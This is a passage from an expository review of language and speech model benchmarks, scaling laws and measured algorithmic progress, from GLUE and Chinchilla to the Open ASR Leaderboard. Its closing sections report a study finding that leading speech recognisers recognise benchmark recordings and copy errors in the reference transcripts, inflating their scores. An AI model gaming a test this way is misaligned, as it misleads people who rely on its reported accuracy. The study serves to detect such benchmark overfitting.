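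Nangia and Bowman call this a conservative estimate. On the grammar task, five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the crowd workers. The workers also learned each task from only 20 examples, while BERT trained on 364,000 for the question-matching task, where it beat them by more than 12 points. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to work out from the data what rule that task's labels followed, so part of BERT's lead probably came from learning the labellers' habits. When they fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

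GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that tests specific points of grammar, logic and general knowledge. Uninformed guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. Language researchers averaged 0.80, and the best model at launch scored 0.28. By July 2019, models had passed people on the main benchmark, but their best diagnostic score was only 0.42.

### Shortcuts

One way to score well without understanding a sentence is to use a rule of thumb that usually works. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for three such rules in models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first:

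| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if... | First sentence | Second sentence (doesn't follow) |
|---|---|---|
| all its words occur in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| it is a complete grammatical part of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

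The models had trained on MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks. In its training set, 2,158 examples fit the first rule and 261 contradict it, so a model that follows the rule is usually right.

McCoy and colleagues wrote templates that produced thousands of new sentence pairs, half of which broke the rules. BERT was 84% accurate on MNLI itself. On the pairs that broke the rules, the four models tested, including BERT, mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT was wrong every time.

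The new pairs were harder for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right and linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, so they were probably not using the same shortcuts as the models.

The problem came largely from the training data. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples, about 8% of the original number, BERT did very well on the new test and no worse on MNLI. BERT also improved on some sentence types left out of the added examples, but still failed completely on others. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcuts work equally well on both.

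### SuperGLUE

GLUE's creators replaced it almost at once with *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They chose its eight tasks from GLUE and about 30 outside proposals, dropping those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people. People scored 89.8 and the best version of BERT scored 71.5. Some of this gap came from the selection, which favoured tasks that people could do and BERT could not.

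Wang and colleagues expected the gap to be hard to close and thought significant progress should require substantial innovations, for instance in learning from few examples. By 2023 people ranked only eighth on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023). One of the five best systems was Google's PaLM, a Transformer with 540 billion parameters. Its high rank suggests that much of the gain came from scaling up known methods, though leading systems also used new training methods.

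Declerck and colleagues argue that the comparison with people was unfair. Models answered the full test sets, while for most tasks people answered only 100 questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, the best of the five models scored 92.4% and people scored 89.0%. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points, so the model's lead could be due to chance. Workers on another task earned only $3.60 an hour, which may have made them less careful.

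Some of the official answers were also wrong or doubtful. One passage says that shower gel is "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", yet the official answer to the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A model can learn patterns in the labels that lead it to such an answer, while a careful reader will be marked wrong. *SuperGLUE* showed rapid progress on its eight tasks, but a score above 89.8 is weak evidence that a model understands English better than people do.

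### GPT-3

Fine-tuning still needed a labelled dataset and a separate model for every task. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with 1.5 billion parameters, showed that a language model could attempt some tasks without fine-tuning, by continuing a suitable text. The results were poor. On CoQA, a test made up of series of questions about passages, GPT-2 had an F1 score of 55, more than 35 points below the best fine-tuned models.

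*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a much larger model would do better. The model, GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters and the same basic design as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

A person uses GPT-3 for a task by describing the task in the prompt, which is the text the model continues. The prompt can also include worked examples. A translation prompt might contain "bread: pain" and "cheese: fromage", followed by "apple:", which the model would probably continue with "pomme". The examples don't change the model's weights and affect its output only as part of the text it continues.

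Brown and colleagues call a prompt without examples "zero-shot", one with a single example "one-shot", and one with several, typically 10 to 100, "few-shot". GPT-3's scores on CoQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that it had to answer without looking anything up, were:

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA (accuracy) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

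GPT-3's 71.2% on TriviaQA was a record for systems that could not look up documents, including fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned models were still ahead on CoQA, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that they were also ahead on SuperGLUE. GPT-3 did badly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension.

Without any examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 26.5 points more than GPT-2 on CoQA, and adding examples raised its score by only another 3.5. The examples may have helped mainly by indicating what form an answer should take. Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises tasks from its training. Its training text came largely from the web, so the team checked whether it included material from the tests. They found that this overlap had little effect on most results, but marked or withheld those they considered doubtful.

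OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters. Average scores on 42 tests rose with model size, and they rose faster when the prompt contained examples. Brown and colleagues had expected this because loss was already known to fall smoothly as models grew, though they warn against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

### What GPT-3 changed

After BERT, researchers began what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" towards larger models. GPT-3 gave them a further reason to expect larger models to perform better, because it could do tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. This also made separate datasets for each new task seem less necessary. Participants in a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely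 from a larger model and more text. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3's size. People also had difficulty telling GPT-3's short news articles from those written by humans.

Later models surpassed GPT-3's scores long ago, helped by better prompting as well as greater size. In 2022 researchers found that large models solved more mathematical and reasoning problems when the examples in the prompt included intermediate steps. A later revision of *Dive into Deep Learning* describes how adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer could help even without examples.

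## Scaling laws and the sources of improvement, 2017 to 2026

OpenAI expected GPT-3 to outperform GPT-2 because of scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data or its training compute. A developer can use such a formula to estimate a large model's loss from much smaller models before paying to train the large one. Forecasters also need to know how far to trust a fitted curve beyond the range of models used to fit it, and how much past progress came from compute, which may not keep growing as fast.

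### Power laws in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team, at Baidu, trained leading networks on growing shares of a training set, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, and looked for the model size that did best with each share. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law,

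$$\varepsilon(m)=\alpha\,m^{\beta}$$

where $m$ is the amount of training data and the exponent $\beta$ is negative. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $\beta$. The last two columns here follow from the exponents:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Error reduction from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong labels | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
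| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Language model, characters | Loss | −0.0936 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Language model, words | Loss | −0.0656 | 4.4% | 39,000 times |

When the exponent is small, progress takes a great deal of data. But the rows aren't fully comparable, because small changes in loss matter more than they seem to. If a word model has a loss of 4.0, doubling its data lowers the loss to 3.82, which reduces perplexity from 55 to 46. More data also can't keep halving the loss, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

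Very different designs had almost the same exponent. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks improved at almost the same rate as each other with more text, as did Deep Speech 2 and an attention-based recogniser with more speech. A better design reduced the error without making it fall faster as data was added. Hestness and colleagues could not explain the exponents, since existing theory mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. They also found that the trend fails at both extremes. With very little data a network does no better than guessing, and with enough data a small network runs out of capacity and stops improving. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

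A scaling exponent measured in one set-up can give wrong predictions for another. The speech exponent implies that increasing the training data from 300 to 2,000 hours of calls should remove 43% of errors, but Microsoft's 2016 convolutional network made only 14% fewer word errors with the extra data. Microsoft used separate language models, which Baidu's experiment did not, and these models had probably already corrected many of the errors that more audio would have fixed. Errors in the reference transcripts also kept the measured error rate up.

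### Model size against data

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that such studies did not let anyone predict the error of a particular model. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effects of size, data and compute separately. They trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and fitted three laws:

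$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the training compute, in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law applies when the other two quantities are not limiting performance. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and ten times as much compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. By comparison, the shape of the network had little effect on the loss, even when Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40.

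A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more. Training therefore costs roughly

$$C\approx 6ND$$

operations, so doubling the model halves the number of tokens the developer can afford. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data only as $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the budget, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Large models of the next two years leaned heavily towards size. GPT-3 saw only 1.7 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, only 1.1.

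Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that these models were much too large for their budgets. The team, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best balance in three ways:

- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, and noted which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best size grew as $C^{0.50}$.
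- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the lowest loss. This gave $C^{0.49}$.
- They fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs, which gave $C^{0.46}$.

All three methods imply that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. The first two methods also give a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

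Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used about as much compute as Gopher's training had, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for Gopher, although the team warned that Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to contain the test text. Chinchilla was also trained with a better algorithm, so the balance between parameters and text may not explain the whole difference. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale, but the hundreds of smaller runs suggested the same balance.

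### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of its length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan's team had not counted the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors. These tables are a tiny share of a large model, but they made up most of Kaplan's smallest models. Pearce and Song fitted a relation to Hoffmann's models which implies that a network with 1 million other parameters has about 4.7 million in its embeddings. In a network with 10 billion other parameters, the embeddings add only 1%.

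To check this, Pearce and Song rewrote Hoffmann's law to exclude embedding parameters and restricted it to Kaplan's range of model sizes. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with embeddings excluded. Replacing Kaplan's learning-rate schedule with Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, but explaining the disagreement would require a fall.

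Kaplan's exponent therefore described small models fairly well but was wrong when developers applied it to models a hundred times larger. A straight line on logarithmic axes can bend beyond the range tested. Hoffmann's results bend slightly at the upper end, which suggests that even Chinchilla's balance may favour model size a little too much.

### A worked loss prediction

The formula from Hoffmann's third method is

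$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of training it on finite data. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{4868}+\frac{410.7}{2517}=1.69+0.08+0.16\approx1.94$$

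This corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9 per token. For Gopher, the second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters reduce the loss by 0.03, less than the 0.09 reduction from Chinchilla's extra text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants were wrong. They recovered the size, compute and loss of 240 runs from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, where the colour of each point shows its loss, and fitted the formula again:

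$$L(N,D)=1.82+\frac{482.0}{N^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.4}{D^{0.3658}}$$

The original had two errors. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the third term by about 13% for a typical training set of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. One clue was the team's narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

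The old constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted Hoffmann's other two methods. The new constants imply about 20, which supports the original advice. Chinchilla's predicted loss hardly changes, from 1.94 to 1.97, but the further reduction predicted from unlimited scaling falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the first term as the entropy of text, which Shannon had tried to measure. A loss of 1.82 is 2.6 bits per token. Tokens in Kaplan's training text averaged 4.2 characters, so this would be about 0.6 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3. The match is only rough, because Hoffmann's team used a different vocabulary and different text from Kaplan's, and Shannon allowed only 27 characters.

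Better formulas don't necessarily make predictions far outside the fitted range reliable. *Skaling* (2026) tests Hoffmann's formula against a newer one. On one full set of runs, the old formula's error was three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The new formula nearly halved the error inside the range but hardly improved the predictions far outside it. When both formulas were fitted to a different selection of runs, the new one did much better than the old one far outside the range.

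### Scaling laws for speech

Speech models follow similar laws. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol of Amazon studied models that learn by predicting parts of a recording from other parts. A formula with terms for model size, data and irreducible loss fit the models' loss as size and data each grew about a hundredfold. They measured loss on this prediction task, not errors in transcripts.

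In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied speech recognition and translation directly, training models with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. They report that they could reliably predict final performance from scale. Larger models did better on languages and dialects with little training data, where recognisers have been weakest. This is evidence that scaling speech models improves task performance as well as the loss.

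### Measuring algorithmic progress

Scaling laws compare models that share a training method, but methods have also improved. Researchers measure these improvements by how much they reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. A new method that needs half as many operations has doubled efficiency.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from published results. They collected the perplexities of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on the Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles. They then fitted Hoffmann's formula with one change, replacing size and data by "effective" quantities that grow with the year $Y$ of publication:

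$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{a(Y-Y_0)},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a reference year, and the fitted rates $a$ and $b$ measure how quickly a parameter or a token became more useful. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets and the rest to better algorithms.

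The figure of 22,000 comes from the fitted trend, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. "Algorithms" here also includes better training text. Because the records are perplexities, it includes careful tuning too, which Melis and colleagues had found to account for much of the progress on the Penn Treebank. Developers adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimate by a factor of about ten.

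### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the gain from better algorithms by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer and undid improvements one at a time, such as newer ways of encoding position or adjusting the learning rate. Most of these changes had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9 because their effects partly overlapped.

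The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Undoing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 did not change the slope of the scaling line. Hestness and colleagues had concluded that better designs don't make such lines steeper, but for language they had compared only recurrent networks.

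Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's balance | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At a computing budget of 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 may amount to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware. Most of the improvement that Ho and colleagues attributed to the passing of time would then come from larger budgets, which increase the benefit of a few inventions.

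Measured progress also depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs of equal compute grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, so measured progress against that baseline is zero. A forecaster who extrapolates from the LSTM comparison may predict gains that users of today's models will not notice.

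The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the factor of 352 is much less certain. The largest Transformer in the study has 29 million parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 10¹⁷ operations to train. The team extrapolated to a budget roughly 100,000 times larger. Kaplan's exponent had failed under the same kind of extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the LSTM's slope, and that more thorough tuning might have improved it. Ho's data can't resolve the question, because versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over time fitted almost as well as the preferred one.

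### If compute growth slows

The two accounts lead to different forecasts. In Ho's model, algorithms improve with time regardless of budgets. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, and efficiency grows 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows about 11-fold. If budgets stopped growing, efficiency would still grow 2.8-fold a year, and progress on a logarithmic scale would be a little under half as fast as before.

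Gundlach's account implies a much sharper slowdown. Developers have already adopted Transformers and Hoffmann's balance, and neither would bring further gains at a fixed budget. The other improvements gave a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or about 9% a year. Adding the whole unexplained gap between 3,360 and 22,000, some of which may come from better training data, raises this only to about 29% a year. A new design could speed up progress again, as the Transformer did, but researchers might not recognise it if its advantage appeared only at budgets no longer available to them.

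Both estimates stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Later models also gained from reinforcement learning and from "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though each answer takes more compute to produce. Slower growth in training budgets would therefore not necessarily slow the improvement in abilities by the same amount.

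### Compute growth and the demand for text

Ho and colleagues use a 2022 estimate that training compute doubles every six months, or about fourfold growth a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a nearly identical 2024 estimate of 4.1 times a year for notable models. Both estimates predate the largest training runs of 2025 and 2026.

If developers follow Hoffmann's balance, the text they need grows with the square root of compute, so at 4.1 times a year it doubles every year. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated these requirements with their first method:

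| Training compute | Best model size | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²³ operations (Gopher's budget) | 67 billion parameters | 1.5 trillion tokens |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 21 trillion |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 10 trillion | 216 trillion |

A budget that grows by a factor of 4.1 each year would go from the first row to the last in about seven years. Developers may need that much text even sooner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers deliberately train some models on far more text than the rule suggests.

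Stricter selection can make each token more useful but leaves fewer of them. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the creators of one carefully filtered web dataset claimed a tenfold gain in training efficiency, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Developers can also repeat text, but Hoffmann's scaling law does not cover repetition because the runs behind it never went through their data more than once.

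The refitted formula can be used to estimate how much running out of new text would limit improvement. With data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.89. Enlarging Chinchilla without adding text could therefore lower its loss of 1.97 by at most 0.08, however much compute its developers used.

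## Speech recognition after the parity claims, 2018 to 2026

Speech researchers ran short of training data long before language model developers did, because people had to transcribe every recording. From 2020 they learned to use audio with rough transcripts or none, and later they combined recognisers with language models already trained on huge amounts of text. By 2026 the leading systems got about one word in twenty wrong on standard English tests. But some had learned to reproduce errors in a test's reference transcripts, and error rates were still several times higher in noisy rooms and when people talked over each other.

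### Learning from audio without transcripts

In 2020 Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook published wav2vec 2.0, which did for sound roughly what BERT had done for text. A convolutional network turns a recording into a series of vectors, about 50 for each second. The training program hides some stretches of the series, and a Transformer uses the rest to work out what is missing. It doesn't have to recreate the sound. For each hidden position it only has to pick the right sound unit, $q$, from a line-up of candidates that also includes units from elsewhere in the recording. If $c$ is the Transformer's vector at that position, the loss is

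$$-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(c,q)/\kappa)}{\sum_{q'}\exp(\text{sim}(c,q')/\kappa)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum covers all the candidates and $\kappa$ is a constant that works like a sampling temperature. Suppose there are three candidates, with similarities of 0.8 for the right one and 0.6 and 0.5 for the others. With $\kappa$ = 0.1, the right one gets a probability of 84%, and the loss is 0.17.

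After this pretraining, engineers fine-tune the network on transcribed speech, usually with CTC. They need far less transcribed speech than before, which matters most for languages with few transcripts. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that recognisers pretrained on unlabelled audio now cover more than 1,000 languages. In English, where transcripts are plentiful, these recognisers have fallen behind other designs.

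### The Conformer

Also in 2020, Anmol Gulati and colleagues at Google introduced the Conformer, an encoder that adds convolution to each layer of a Transformer. Self-attention can connect any two points in a recording, but it has to learn from examples that neighbouring slices usually belong to the same sound. Convolution combines only nearby slices, so it suits short patterns such as the burst of a "t".

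The Conformer keeps the main drawback of self-attention, which is that the number of attention scores grows with the square of the recording's length. A minute of speech has 6,000 slices, which would require 36 million scores for every attention calculation. Engineers therefore merge neighbouring slices first. Merging them eight to one leaves 750 vectors and about 560,000 scores. Nvidia's Fast Conformer, which merges slices this way, is about twice as fast as the original, according to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a blog post by Hugging Face, which hosts many open models.

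A Conformer needs a decoder to turn its vectors into text. CTC is the simplest and fastest choice, but it predicts each token without using the earlier ones. A transducer adds a small network that takes them into account. One version, the token-and-duration transducer (TDT), also predicts how many slices of audio each token lasts, so the program can skip slices.

### Whisper

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained Whisper (2022) on 680,000 hours of web recordings that already had transcripts. The recordings were in English and other languages, and ran to 57 times as many hours as Deep Speech 2's English training data. Transcripts from the web are called "weak" labels because they can be incomplete, badly timed or tidied up by an editor. Radford and colleagues relied on the amount and variety of the data to outweigh these faults.

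Whisper is an ordinary Transformer encoder-decoder that processes audio in 30-second windows. Special tokens at the start of the output specify the language and whether to transcribe or translate, so one model can handle 99 languages. It also works on many kinds of recordings without fine-tuning. Its drawbacks come mostly from the decoder, which is slow because it generates one token at a time. The decoder also reproduces the habits of the people who wrote the web transcripts used for training, and it can produce fluent text that nobody spoke.

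### Language models as decoders

The newest design replaces the decoder with a pretrained language model. An encoder, often a Conformer, turns the recording into vectors, and a small network converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for tokens. The language model then generates the transcript as a continuation of this input. Because it was trained on far more text than any collection of transcribed speech contains, it can spell names and technical terms that never appeared in the training audio.

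This design resembles the old hidden Markov recogniser, which also used a separate language model to estimate which words were plausible, but the two parts are now trained together. The language model makes the system slower and more expensive to run. Its training text may also include the transcripts of public test sets.

### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Since September 2023, Hugging Face has run the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of automatic speech recognition (ASR) models. By October 2025 it listed 64 models from 18 organisations. The English ranking uses eight test sets: two of audiobooks, two of financial calls, and one each of meetings, TED talks, European Parliament speeches, and a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos.

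The scoring program applies the same rules to every transcript, dropping fillers and punctuation, converting text to lower case, and standardising spelling and numbers. This prevents a system from losing points for writing "colour" instead of "color", and stops developers from writing special clean-up rules for each test. However, the score doesn't show whether a transcript is properly punctuated.

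Srivastav and colleagues report these results for October 2025. The times follow from their speed measurements, all on the same type of graphics processor:

| Recogniser | Decoder | Languages | Average WER | Time to transcribe an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Language model | 1 | 5.63% | 8.6 seconds |
| IBM Granite Speech 3.3 8B | Language model | 5 | 5.74% | 25 seconds |
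| Nvidia Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | TDT | 1 | 6.05% | 1.1 seconds |
| Nvidia Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 1 | 7.40% | 1.3 seconds |
| OpenAI Whisper large v3 | Transformer | 99 | 7.44% | 25 seconds |
| SpeechBrain wav2vec 2.0 | CTC | 1 | 14.4% | 8 seconds |

The top four systems all combined a Conformer with a language model. Parakeet TDT was only 0.42 points less accurate than the leader and eight times as fast. These models also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder. It also doesn't show how much the decoder affected wav2vec 2.0, which ranked 52nd. The leaderboard included encoders of this kind only with CTC, and the version in the table is named after LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks unlike most of the test material.

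Covering more languages made models slightly less accurate in English. Parakeet's average English error rate rose from 6.05% to 6.32% when Nvidia extended it from one language to 25. The rate for Canary 1B, another Nvidia model, rose from 6.50% to 7.15% when it went from four languages to 25. Versions of Whisper fine-tuned for English were more accurate in English than the original but could no longer handle most of its other languages.

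In a March 2026 revision, Srivastav and colleagues put the best average error rate at 5.42%, down slightly from 5.63%. The choice of recordings makes a much larger difference. On long recordings, Hugging Face reported error rates of 6.43% for Whisper large v3 and 6.68% for Parakeet CTC in November 2025, but the March revision gives 11.2% and 12.9%. The models had not changed, so the test must have become harder. It may now include African American speech, on which recognisers have done worse, since the revised paper also cites a collection of it.

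### Errors copied from the reference transcripts

The leaderboard's average weights every test set equally, so the 5 hours of parliamentary speeches in VoxPopuli count as much as 119 hours of company earnings calls. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts, like Switchboard's, contain many mistakes, so a recogniser can be penalised for transcribing the speech correctly.

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues tested whether 11 open recognisers had adapted to the benchmark in ways that don't help elsewhere. They work at Hume AI, which sells voice AI and has an interest in how customers judge its competitors. Each of their three tests used cases where the audio alone doesn't justify the exact wording of the reference transcript.

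The first test concerns errors in the reference transcript. Four recognisers transcribed VoxPopuli, and the team flagged a passage as a reference error when all four differed from the reference in the same way. This gave 1,113 errors in 745 clips, affecting roughly 3% of all words. People who had corrected part of the same material had also marked 93% of these errors. To avoid judging the recognisers against their own votes, the team scored each one on errors that the other three had flagged.

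The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the flagged errors. The other five, all at 6.5% or above, reproduced at most about 10%. On errors identified by human annotators alone, the first group reproduced 38% to 52% and the second 7% to 19%.

Some of this pattern is automatic, since copying a reference error lowers the measured error rate. But the effect is large enough to matter for the ranking. The six leaders reproduced 22% of the flagged errors on average, and the others 5%. With reference errors in 3% of the words, that difference amounts to about half a percentage point of WER. The March 2026 record on the whole leaderboard was only 0.2 points better than the October one.

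In the second test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced a number in the recording, such as the "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts", and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. The top models recovered about 40% of the silenced numbers in LibriSpeech. Some of these could be good guesses from the surrounding words, so the team also measured the probability each model gave the number when the whole clip was silent, and subtracted that. For several of the six leaders, the sound of the rest of the recording still made the correct number more likely.

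The third test uses alternative spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli's references always have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's have "Mister". A model that always uses one spelling will match only one collection, and one that chooses at random will match each about half the time. Six of the 11 models matched both collections significantly more often than chance. Eight of the 11 beat chance on pairs such as "any one" and "anyone", which both occur within LibriSpeech, so they could apparently tell apart different parts of the same collection.

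### What triggers the copying

Lebryk and colleagues then changed the recordings to find out what the models were reacting to. For one control, they collected European Parliament speeches from June 2026, after the models' training had ended, and prepared them in the same way as VoxPopuli. For another, they added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each original clip. The shares of reference errors reproduced were:

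| Recogniser | VoxPopuli | New speeches | VoxPopuli with conversation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 15% | 5% |
| Granite Speech | 21% | 12% | 20% |
| Higgs Audio | 21% | 17% | 3% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 19% | 5% |
| Parakeet TDT | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Whisper large v3 | 2% | 7% | 2% |

Five of the six leading models copied far fewer errors when the conversation was added, even though it didn't change the words being tested. Adding another VoxPopuli clip had no such effect. The models evidently recognised the benchmark from the sound of the whole recording. Copying also fell for many models when a synthetic voice unconnected with the benchmark read the same sentences, but it mostly persisted with synthetic copies of the test speakers' voices.

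On the new speeches, most of the leaders copied fewer errors, but Phi-4 copied as many as before, and Voxtral and Whisper copied more, so the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. Some agreement with faulty references is therefore normal for this kind of material, perhaps because models and official transcribers tidy up speech in similar ways. Not all of the 18% to 30% comes from adapting to VoxPopuli.

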